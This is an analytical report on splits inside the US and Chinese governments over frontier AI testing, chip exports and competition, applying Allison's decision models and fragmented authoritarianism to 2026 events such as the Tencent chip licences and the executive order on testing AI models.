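# Splits inside the US and Chinese governments over AI safety and competition

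## The agencies involved and what counts as a split between them

By May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of 150,000 AI chips to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, according to licensing data that Eastland and Ford describe in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. In January 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had already put Tencent on its list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military.

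A difference like this one, between units of one government over AI safety or competition, counts as a split when it shows in what the units say, propose or do. Overlapping duties make a split likely but do not count as one on their own, and neither does a dispute between an agency and a company. In early 2026, the Pentagon disagreed with the AI developer Anthropic over how the armed forces may use its models, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute became a split inside the government only because the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly kept using Anthropic's technology, as TechSpot recounts in *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

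The US and Chinese governments are both split internally over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Outsiders can see far less of the splits within the Chinese government.

### Treating a state as one actor

Most discussion of an AI race between the two countries ignores such differences and describes "Washington" and "Beijing" as two actors reacting to each other. Treating a state as one decision-maker with one set of preferences is called the unitary-actor assumption. This means assuming that the state can rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, and that its units then carry out whatever choice follows from that ranking.

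Analysts have good reasons to work this way. In the simplest model of an arms race, each of two states either races or holds back, which gives four possible outcomes. The analyst needs only one ranking of those outcomes per state to work out what each will do. With ten agencies inside each state, the analyst needs twenty rankings, plus rules for who may propose, who may veto and who carries out the decision. Outsiders rarely know any of that, because they see orders, licences and treaties but seldom the meetings that produced them. A second reason is that in both countries one person at the top can end an argument between agencies.

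The Tencent licences can be read as evidence for or against the assumption that the US government acts as a single player. President Trump had agreed in late 2025 to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its older H200 processors to approved Chinese buyers. Commerce officials were therefore carrying out his decision, while the Pentagon kept a list that serves another purpose, so a model with a single American player leaves out very little. However, officials still had to choose the buyers and quantities, and they chose a company that the Pentagon had already blacklisted. The practical effect is also uncertain. None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

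A split makes the assumption misleading only when a state does something that no single ranking of outcomes would lead it to do, or when policy changes because authority moved from one agency to another while the leader and the leader's aims stayed the same.

### The American agencies

Three steps in 2026 set most of the current American roles, and none of them replaced the earlier ones. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, described itself as the industry's main point of contact in the government.

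On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the NSA director decides when a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order does not give the government power to license a model or stop its release.

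In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, having ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Gulf News, in *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, lists four leaders: the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

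The agencies also still have their older duties. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the planned US-China dialogue about AI, covers both governments agency by agency.

| US unit | What it is responsible for in AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Licenses exports of AI chips through its Bureau of Industry and Security; houses the standards institute NIST, of which CAISI is a part | Eastland and Ford; Asia Society |
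| CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026) | Tests frontier models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers; cannot block a release | CAISI; Asia Society |
| Pentagon | Buys AI for the armed forces; lists Chinese companies that it links to China's military | TechSpot; Eastland and Ford |
| NSA | Collects signals intelligence and attacks and defends networks, as part of the Pentagon; decides which models are "covered" | TechSpot; White House |
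| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Coordinates the intelligence agencies; its director leads the Super Intelligence Force | Financial Express |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House; helped to draft the June order | Asia Society |
| Treasury | Leads the trade talks with China from which the AI dialogue came; sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Asia Society; White House |
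| State Department | Covers arms control, escalation risk and strategic stability, including risks from new technology | Asia Society |
| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 | Asia Society |
| White House advisers | The science office promotes AI and had a hand in the 2025 AI Action Plan; the chief of staff, with the president, oversees the Super Intelligence Force | Asia Society; Gulf News |

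The Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both the US and Chinese governments, meaning that the bodies that can evaluate AI models are not the ones with power. In the US, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, yet it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and as of November it had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The NSA has far more influence in the bureaucracy but was not built around testing frontier models.

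A whole department is often too broad a unit for identifying splits. The Commerce Department contains both the bureau that licenses chip exports to China and the centre that tests AI models for dangers, and their officials may have different outlooks.

### The Chinese agencies

Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, and the two sides announced a dialogue on AI. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* then mapped the Chinese bodies that might take part, in two main layers. Ministries and bodies of similar rank write almost all the AI regulations. Above them, senior leaders and commissions of the Chinese Communist Party give political direction and approval, and the party holds the real power.

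| Chinese unit | What it is responsible for in AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces the binding AI rules; runs mandatory registration and testing of models before deployment | Sheehan |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; informally coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the plan to spread AI through the economy | Sheehan |
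| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Leads on industrial uses and technical standards; co-signs the CAC's AI rules | Sheehan |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises the leadership on the long-term course of science; funds major national projects | Sheehan |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Leads AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates | Sheehan |
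| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Gathers foreign intelligence; takes part in testing that concerns cyber vulnerabilities | Sheehan |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Polices cybercrime and regulates the network security of companies | Asia Society |
| People's Liberation Army (PLA), under the Central Military Commission (CMC) | Tracks commercial AI breakthroughs and connects them to military users, through a channel of its own | Asia Society |
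| Party commissions | Direct and approve the work of the ministries; the CAC serves as the office of the cyberspace commission, and MOST as the office of the science and technology commission | Sheehan |

An agency's influence depends a good deal on the leaders above it. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the commission that the CAC serves, which gives the regulator a close link to Xi. The NDRC has ties to at least three senior leaders, including Vice Premier He Lifeng, who used to run it. Sheehan says he does not know how much these ties matter.

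Foreigners do not always meet the agencies that matter. When the two governments held a first dialogue on AI in 2024, the Chinese delegation came from the MFA, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the party's foreign affairs commission. The PLA and the two security ministries were not listed. China also has no single state body comparable to CAISI. The nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions. The network does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

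### Four questions on which agencies can differ

Much confusion about these splits comes from treating four separate questions as one: how dangerous frontier models are, who should test them, what limits each government should accept on its own use of them, and how to compete with the other country.

The first depends heavily on which danger an official has in mind. For most of the past five years the CAC concentrated on "content security", meaning the risk that a model would weaken the party's control over online content. More recently it and the bodies under it have taken up AI-enabled cyberattacks and psychological harm, and in 2025 two of those bodies published a framework that treats loss of human control as an extreme risk. In the US, Executive Order 14409 deals with advanced cyber capabilities, while the NNSA looks for nuclear and radiological risks. Two agencies can both call a model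 dangerous but mean different risks, in which case a test that satisfies one will be of little use to the other.

Officials who agree about the danger may fight even harder over who should test AI models, which is a question of authority and access to the models. In Washington, CAISI, the NSA and ONCD all had claims to the testing role in 2026. Sheehan heard that parts of the Chinese bureaucracy competed in 2024 to control a planned AI safety institute, and the government settled on the looser CnAISDA instead.

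Limits on the state's own use of AI raise a different problem, because the agency is regulating itself. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to cut Anthropic off unless the company dropped its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An official can take that position and still think the technology is extremely dangerous, and may want it for that reason.

Agencies disagree about which competition policies count as tough. Many in Congress see a licence to sell chips to China as soft, but Nvidia and AMD argue that the sales help American national security. An official who accepts that argument will sign the licence and still consider himself tough on China.

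This is why placing agencies on a single line from hawk to dove is misleading: an agency's position often doesn't predict its answers to all four questions. The NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to need special handling, but it also reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. Both fit its mission, since a program that finds software flaws is useful to the agency but dangerous in an enemy's hands. The NSA is therefore cautious about who else gets the capability, while being permissive about its own use. Clayton, who leads an inquiry into the risks of AI, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so he evidently counts losing the race among those risks.

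### How good the evidence is

Evidence for a split comes in six main kinds. From the strongest to the weakest they are:

1. Conflicting formal acts, such as a licence from one department and a blacklisting by another. Anyone can check them, but the dates matter. Commerce also approved chips for Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon had listed those three briefly in February 2026, withdrew the list, and named them again in June, after the approvals. Only the Tencent licence plainly conflicts with an earlier listing that stood.
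2. Changes between the draft and the final version of a rule. These show which agency gained ground, though seldom why. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI; when the final regulation came in 2025, MIIT had the lead.
3. Public statements by an agency. They commit the agency, but they also advertise it. CAISI presented itself as the industry's main contact four weeks before Trump gave the NSA the decision about which models are "covered".
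4. Interviews with named officials, such as Clayton's. The speaker has a reputation to lose, and may still be speaking only for himself.
5. Anonymous leaks, which can come from people who were in the room and who want something.
6. Outside inference from organisation charts, careers or the order of signatures on a document. The NDRC has been the second signatory on important Chinese AI rules since mid-2023, from which one may infer growing influence. Sheehan calls parts of his own account informed speculation.

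The order reflects how sure one can be that a split exists, not how much it matters. A rumoured split over an important decision may matter more than a formal conflict over a trivial one.

Much of the American story rests on leaks, so they need particular care. In October 2026 the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites two unnamed officials. The one at the White House blamed coordination problems with Commerce, while the senior official at Commerce said that the Commerce Secretary had himself invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre six months earlier. Each account favours the side it came from. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried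 by ABC News, that the White House arrangement was under way informally. There is therefore fair support for the claim that control moved, but the two sides' conflicting accounts leave the reason unsettled.

Weak evidence can also add up when the sources are independent. The news outlet Axios reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos, but Reuters could not verify the report, as The Indian Express notes in *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist*. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), published later in June, implies that the agency did have access.

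### Leaks, staging and the division of labour

Information about internal government decisions often becomes public in the United States but rarely does in China. In the United States, former officials talk to reporters, companies sue, and a congressional committee can publish a department's licensing records, which is how the Tencent figure became public. China's leadership never announced that it had made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy, and Sheehan could not confirm how the coordination works.

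Differences in how visible splits are can greatly distort any comparison between the two governments. Suppose that each has twenty real splits in a year, and that 60% of the American ones become visible but only 5% of the Chinese ones. A careful reader of the news would count twelve in Washington and one in Beijing and conclude that China is united. Nobody knows the true rates, so the counts cannot settle which government is more divided, and a lack of visible splits in Beijing is weak evidence of agreement.

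Washington is open only in comparison with Beijing. The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The benchmarks for cyber capability are classified, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report about its use of Mythos. Disputes at Commerce are therefore easier to see than disputes among the intelligence agencies, and the public record probably makes Commerce look more prone to disputes than it is.

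The opposite error is to see a split where none exists. Two agencies may behave differently because they have different jobs. When the MFA speaks abroad about cooperation on AI while the PLA looks for military uses, both may be doing what the leadership asked. Overlap between agencies can also be deliberate. The Asia Society describes the Chinese system as "fragmented by design", with agencies that check one another and a leader who balances portfolios among his deputies. A government may also stage a disagreement, since a negotiator gains leverage by pointing to hardliners at home who will accept no more, even if those hardliners don't exist.

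An agency that gives up authority, staff or a rule it wanted has probably been in a real contest, since a division of labour would take nothing from it. The parts of the NSA that lost Mythos 5 meet this test. The test can seldom be applied to Chinese cases, but it can be applied to the National Data Administration, which Beijing created under the NDRC in 2023 to put the country's data to economic use. This took some power over data away from the CAC, which had concentrated on regulating it. The new body's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise.

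## Why agencies in one government take different positions

Officials who serve the same leader often reach different conclusions about AI, largely because they have different jobs. An agency's position can come from its mandate, its budget and staff, the information it receives, the outside groups it depends on, or what its officials must do to win promotion.

### What pushes agencies apart

Officials answer for different failures depending on their agency's mandate. The CAC is blamed if a chatbot spreads forbidden political content, and the NDRC if growth stalls. In April 2023, the CAC drafted rules for generative AI that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes this standard as effectively impossible to meet. The NDRC pushed instead for reviews of how each new regulation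 would affect the economy.

The clearest sign that an agency's mandate shapes its officials' views is an official who changes position after changing jobs. An internet regulator who moves to a planning agency and starts asking for looser rules has probably adopted the new agency's view. Senior officials adopt their agency's view less reliably. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) points out that the US defence secretary at first took a fairly dovish line during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although many of his uniformed subordinates were hawks.

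Funding and staffing affect which solutions an agency proposes. Officials tend to describe a new danger as a problem for their existing staff and tools, because the funds will then come to them. According to the Asia Society, CAISI's agreements to test the models of five leading developers have strengthened the case for a larger CAISI budget. CAISI officials would have a reason to make that case even if testing did little good, though the case may be right. Offering the same programme to another agency would help reveal their motives. Officials who favour pre-release testing at their own agency but oppose it elsewhere were probably thinking of the budget. The Treasury will have an important part in the planned AI dialogue with China but has few staff to spare for it, so it may concentrate on the financial risks it already understands.

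Agencies with the same goals can also disagree because they have different information. Suppose officials at the NSA and the Commerce Department both think there is a 10% chance that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and both would delay its release if the chance were above 20%. The NSA then obtains a classified test result that is four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. This raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%, so the NSA now wants a delay. Commerce, which has not seen the result, still puts the chance at 10% and does not want one.

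The split came from a difference in information if Commerce supports a delay once it sees the result, but not if it accepts the 31% and still opposes one. Bendor and Hammond stress this distinction because officials who share a goal but hold different beliefs will usually try to persuade one another, while those with different goals bargain. In China, information also travels up through separate channels. The Asia Society thinks the CAC's warnings about AI probably reach the top leaders quickly because of Cai Qi's position above it, and the PLA passes on its own assessments.

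An agency that depends on outside clients for help tends to argue for what those clients want. AI companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack, arms makers supply the equipment that armed forces want, and local governments carry out much of what Chinese ministries plan. Liaoning Province, for example, aims to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. A ministry that relies on provinces like Liaoning to spread AI has good reason to resist rules that would slow them down.

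Company influence on an agency is hard to prove. Baidu had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the CAC published its draft rules, and the company quietly lobbied to soften them. The final rules of July 2023 were softer, but Chinese scholars had openly asked for similar changes, so the softening alone does not show that Baidu's lobbying worked. Better evidence would be a company's own wording in the final text, or an agency reversing its position soon after its clients reverse theirs.

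Officials also consider their careers. In China, the order in which agencies sign a major regulation helps determine their budgets and their officials' promotions, according to Singer and Sheehan. An official may therefore fight to sign second rather than third even if the text stays the same. Provincial leaders have backed projects that use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly to show Beijing that they are competent. In the United States, the White House pushed out Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he took charge of CAISI, because he had worked for Anthropic. His removal could lead other officials to avoid similar associations.

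Career incentives can hide a split as well as cause one, because an official whose next promotion depends on one leader will be inclined to repeat that leader's views. The best test is to compare colleagues in the same agency, who share a mandate. If those close to retirement criticise a policy that their ambitious colleagues praise, the agency's mandate cannot explain the difference.

### Allison's three models

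The American political scientist Graham Allison gave the best-known account of how such differences turn into state action. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), he explained the American blockade of Cuba in three different ways. He expanded the argument in a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971).

Allison compares foreign policy to a game of chess on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer will naturally assume that one person is moving the pieces to win. But the pieces might belong to several loosely allied organisations, each moving its own according to a fixed routine, or several players with different aims might be bargaining over every move. In his 1971 book, Allison called these three possibilities the rational actor, organisational process and governmental politics models.

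All three can explain the same decision about AI. Suppose a developer gives the US government early access to a new model, and the government asks the developer to delay the release by 30 days.

In the rational actor model, the government has one set of aims, such as preventing cyberattacks and staying ahead of China, and it chooses the option that serves them best. It might estimate that delaying an AI model's release by 30 days would give software makers time to fix the flaws that the AI model can find. By that estimate, the delay would prevent $6 billion of damage and cost $4 billion in lost advantage over China, while a longer delay would cost more and prevent little extra damage. If this explanation is right, the decision should change when the costs and benefits change. If a Chinese company were about to release an equally capable AI model, a delay would prevent much less damage, and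 the government would not ask for one.

The organisational process model explains a government's decisions by the routines its agencies already have. On this explanation, the delay lasts 30 days because the testing centre's standard set of tests takes 30 days. Those tests cover cyberattacks, so dangers the centre has no test for don't affect the decision. Leaders can start or stop the routine, but they can seldom redesign it quickly. Allison gives a real example of slow procedure from the missile crisis, when ten days passed between the decision to send a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, partly because the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly. If the explanation is right, the next AI model should also be delayed by about 30 days, however dangerous it is.

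In the governmental politics model, the delay is the result of a bargain. The testing centre wanted 60 days, and White House advisers who promote the industry wanted none. They settled on 30 days without a public announcement, which neither side had proposed. Under this explanation, the outcome should change if an influential adviser resigns or someone else chairs the meeting, even if the AI model and the Chinese competition stay the same.

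A single 30-day delay fits all three explanations. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know whether delays across a series of decisions varied with the danger, stayed the same, or changed with the people involved.

### Objections to Allison

Allison's critics have long doubted that a president needs to bargain with people he appointed. Bendor and Hammond quote Stephen Krasner, who raised this objection in 1972. The president chooses most of the important officials, who "must share his values", and he sets the rules. He can make the bureaucracy give him options on issues that interest him, and on other issues agencies still avoid policies that might anger him. The missile crisis supports Krasner, because on Allison's own evidence Kennedy seems to have favoured the blockade, so it was hardly a compromise that nobody intended.

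Bendor and Hammond accept much of this but describe when a president has to make concessions to his subordinates. They may have allies outside the executive branch, above all in Congress, who can cause him trouble. They may also know more than he does, although they are then more likely to influence him through the options they present than to bargain openly. Or he may not be paying attention. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl, which found bureaucratic politics mostly where the president and his top aides neglected an issue or had no clear preference. By autumn 2026 AI plainly had Trump's attention, which favours Krasner's view. But the Tencent licences suggest that a president who follows AI does not follow every licence and test.

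Bendor and Hammond's own criticisms are about the logic of Allison's three models. They think he made his rational actor far too simple, with a single decision to make, hardly any uncertainty and no rival who reacts. A more realistic single actor can vary its behavior on purpose, because in some games a player does best by being unpredictable, for instance by inspecting closely on some days and casually on others. An outsider could mistake this variation for a quarrel between agencies. A defender of Allison can answer that a government can be unpredictable without making its agencies fight over staff and authority.

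They also deny that simple routines make an organisation predictable. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with simple moves, but no one could ever play all the possible games. Organisations also aren't always slower or less intelligent than their members, because several teams can work on a problem at once. If three agencies independently test a model, and each has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Overlap between testing agencies may therefore be a useful safeguard, provided that they use different methods and that someone acts on a warning even when only one agency gives it. This criticism leaves a weaker version of the organisational process model, in which routines limit what an agency can do at short notice but don't let an analyst forecast everything it will do.

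Bendor and Hammond object that the governmental politics model contains too much. It includes everything from officials' personalities to the old favors they owe one another, so it can account for almost any outcome once the outcome is known. It also explains little about how rank affects the bargaining. Allison published a revised edition with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revised edition left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved. Analysts can still use the model if they write down beforehand which agencies matter, what each one wants and who can overrule whom, and then check whether the resulting prediction comes true.

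### Fragmented authoritarianism and Xi's commissions

Allison developed his models mainly from American cases. The closest equivalent for China is fragmented authoritarianism, the view that agencies with overlapping authority bargain over policy below the top leadership. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set it out in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions, including the plans for the Three Gorges dam. Ministries and provinces often had the same rank, so neither could give the other orders. A project could advance only if enough of them agreed after long negotiations, or if someone above them all stepped in.

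Andrew Mertha revised the account in 2009, based partly on disputes over other dams. He found that journalists, activists and dissatisfied officials had learned to enter the bargaining, if they presented an issue well and found allies inside the state. The scholars who held roundtables and published proposals to soften the CAC's draft rules in 2023 fit his version well.

The main counter-argument is that Xi has since centralized decision-making. In 2018 he turned several informal party leading groups into permanent commissions, and in 2023 the party added a commission for science and technology. A commission under a senior leader can direct ministries, which have no authority over one another. Singer and Sheehan's history is consistent with this. The CAC became the dominant technology regulator from 2020, when the leaders were confident in Chinese AI and the economy could bear strict rules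 (it grew by 8.4% in 2021). The NDRC gained influence after growth had dropped to 3.1% and ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022. If so, the agencies' influence depends on the leaders' priorities, and bargaining between agencies explains rather little.

The timing of events in 2023 does not fit this argument well. Singer and Sheehan date the turn towards growth to late 2022, but the CAC still published its very strict draft the following April, and the softer version came only after three months of objections. If the commissions had taken full control of AI policy, the first draft should already have reflected the new priority. However, the leaders may not yet have made their wishes clear to the CAC.

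The Asia Society finds that agencies' responsibilities have overlapped more since the 2022 party congress because Xi divides responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. The NDRC formally belongs to Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, but He Lifeng still has a network of allies there. A leader who divides responsibility this way keeps the final say while his agencies compete. Recentralisation and fragmentation can therefore coexist, with the commissions setting the direction and the ministries fighting over rules, money and rank. This view would be wrong if ministries stopped trying to change one another's drafts after a commission gave its instructions.

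### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society divides the work of governing frontier models into five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorisation. No agency in either country performs all five, so the bodies that can evaluate a model are not the ones with power over it. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other research bodies can test models but may lack the authority to define national-security priorities. The foreign ministry has neither the staff to assess a model nor the rank to direct the Cyberspace Administration of China or the People's Liberation Army.

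The briefing uses the gap to explain why talks between the two governments produce so little, even when their leaders support them. Whether the gap also causes splits inside each government is a separate question, but it plausibly could. An agency that has authority but no evaluators must trust another agency's judgement, hire its own team or try to take control of the existing experts, and the last two options create a rival. The order of events in Washington fits this explanation. CAISI already had expertise without regulatory power when ONCD made what the Asia Society calls a "major power play" to lead on frontier models. By comparison, the NNSA has its own evaluators and a clear responsibility for nuclear risks, and the Asia Society mentions no contest over its tests. However, the NNSA is only one agency, and its tests are secret.

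In other cases, the dispute came before the gap or widened it. The contest over China's planned AI safety institute ended with CnAISDA, which has no regulatory power. In June 2026, two months after the White House removed Burns, administration officials reportedly reduced CAISI's influence further by telling it to pause publishing its evaluations while they implemented the new executive order.

The gap therefore gives agencies a reason to fight over testing, and the outcome of that fight can widen the gap by weakening the experts. It explains much less about agencies' other disagreements. Nothing suggests, for instance, that a lack of expertise or authority led to the conflict over Tencent.

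### Four ways a dispute is settled

The leader may decide a dispute, the agencies may compromise, one agency may have a veto, or each agency may act alone. The effects of these arrangements are easiest to compare in the earlier example, where a testing centre wants a 60-day delay and White House advisers want none.

| How the dispute ends | What the developer hears | What happens to the split |
|---|---|---|
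| The leader decides | Whatever the leader prefers, for example no delay | The losing side has to comply, though it may do so slowly |
| The agencies compromise | A request for about 30 days | Both sides can reopen the argument over the next model |
| The advisers have a veto | No request | The disagreement continues, mostly out of sight |
| Each acts alone | A request for 60 days from the centre and encouragement to release from the advisers | Everyone can see it, and the developer chooses whom to follow |

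Trump's decision to allow H200 sales is an example of the first. The Chinese rules on generative AI look like a compromise, since the CAC remained first signatory but accepted softer terms, and the NDRC signed second. Burns's removal worked as a White House veto over who led a Commerce Department centre, and Commerce then had to find someone else. In China, the NDRC can step in when the commerce ministry handles a sensitive case involving technology or capital. In the Tencent case, agencies acted alone, at least on the choice of buyer.

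A veto helps whichever side prefers what happens when the government doesn't act. Pre-release testing is voluntary in the United States, so the power to block a testing request helps those who want speed. Registration is mandatory in China, so the power to block an approval helps those who want delay.

A policy outcome alone often does not show how officials reached it. If an AI model comes out on schedule, the president may have wanted it released, or one office may have blocked a request to delay it that he never heard about. The release is good evidence of the president's preference only in the first case.

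Leaders sometimes reorganise the agencies instead of settling the argument. Bendor and Hammond cite Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 US defence budget, in which he considered plans to merge the armed services into new joint commands. Schilling expected the old quarrels to continue inside the new commands, such as the one between the Air Force and the Navy over whether to launch nuclear strikes from land or sea. But different people would be deciding, and they might reach a different decision. By the same reasoning, moving officials of the AI testing centre from the Commerce Department to the White House would not end the disagreement over testing, but it would give the president's staff more say in the outcome.

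## United States: the dispute over who tests frontier models

The US government's centre for testing AI models has had three names since 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order also required developers to tell the government when they were building advanced models and to share their test results with the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute continued to operate within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body.

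In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that it would no longer limit innovators. The institute's work stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists studying rival countries' models and resisting foreign regulation of American technology among CAISI's duties. CAISI was also to lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The limit to unclassified work became a weakness a year later, when security officials wanted the testing role for themselves.

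### April and May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds and exploits flaws in software, made testing urgent. The Daily Beast, citing Politico, reports that officials knew of Mythos in February and feared for critical infrastructure by the time Anthropic gave selected companies access in April.

CAISI had no stable leadership after the White House forced out Collin Burns in April. His successor resigned after a few months.

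On 5 May CAISI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first. Three days later, CAISI removed the announcement from its website. Its staff were told to do so but not why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The Wall Street Journal later reported, in a story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that White House officials wanted the page down while they finished an executive order. The agreements may well have continued, since CAISI kept testing models internally.

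In the same week, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that new models might go through a process like the one for new drugs, which companies cannot sell until the Food and Drug Administration approves them. Within hours, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett then said that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI models.

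The dispute over who should test the models became public on 11 May. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post story by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, cited two people familiar with a plan to give the intelligence agencies a larger role. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), under Sean Cairncross, had proposed a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Commerce officials opposed it, and one person described the contest as a "knife fight". MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), which quotes the Post at length, adds that some intelligence officials wanted to make testing mandatory. Several people told Defense One (2026) that the NSA was already testing Mythos by then.

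### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing, and Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign it on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way.

David Sacks had called the president that morning. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI adviser until March and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between the previous evening and that morning, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier in the week and had reportedly said he would not oppose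 it. These accounts all come from unnamed sources, though several outlets agree on them. Trump said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Twelve days later Trump signed an order after all. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had urged him to, according to a second Wall Street Journal story, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times). The story calls the order a slimmed-down version, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the leaked draft was already voluntary, put the NSA in charge of a classified benchmark and ruled out compulsory licensing. The clear difference is that developers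 would have given the government access for up to 90 days under the draft, compared with 30 under the signed order.

Even this difference is hard to measure, because the two periods may end at different points. According to press accounts, the 90 days end when a model is released. The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure who get early access. A developer could therefore meet both limits by giving a model to the government on 1 March, to trusted partners on 31 March and to the public on 30 May. Just Security argues that reports of a 30-day review before public release are mistaken, and that the partners might keep their privileged access indefinitely.

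The signed order gave neither contender the lead role in testing. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create the classified cyber benchmark and the voluntary framework, and it let the NSA director decide which models count as "covered". Those agencies need only consult Commerce, through the head of NIST. The White House text names neither CAISI nor ODNI. Cairncross therefore did not get his intelligence centre, although the order requires that he be consulted on the threshold.

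The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that an earlier draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. Frazier and Rozenshtein don't mention a mandate in the draft they analysed, so either officials had already cut it or The Next Web misdescribed the text. Comparing the successive drafts would give much better evidence of what Commerce lost than what the officials involved have told reporters.

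Opinions differed on who had won. The Journal's June story calls the order a victory for Cairncross and Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in evaluating models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents it as proof that the "accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible, still dominated. Both can be right, since security agencies gained influence over a process that no company has to join.

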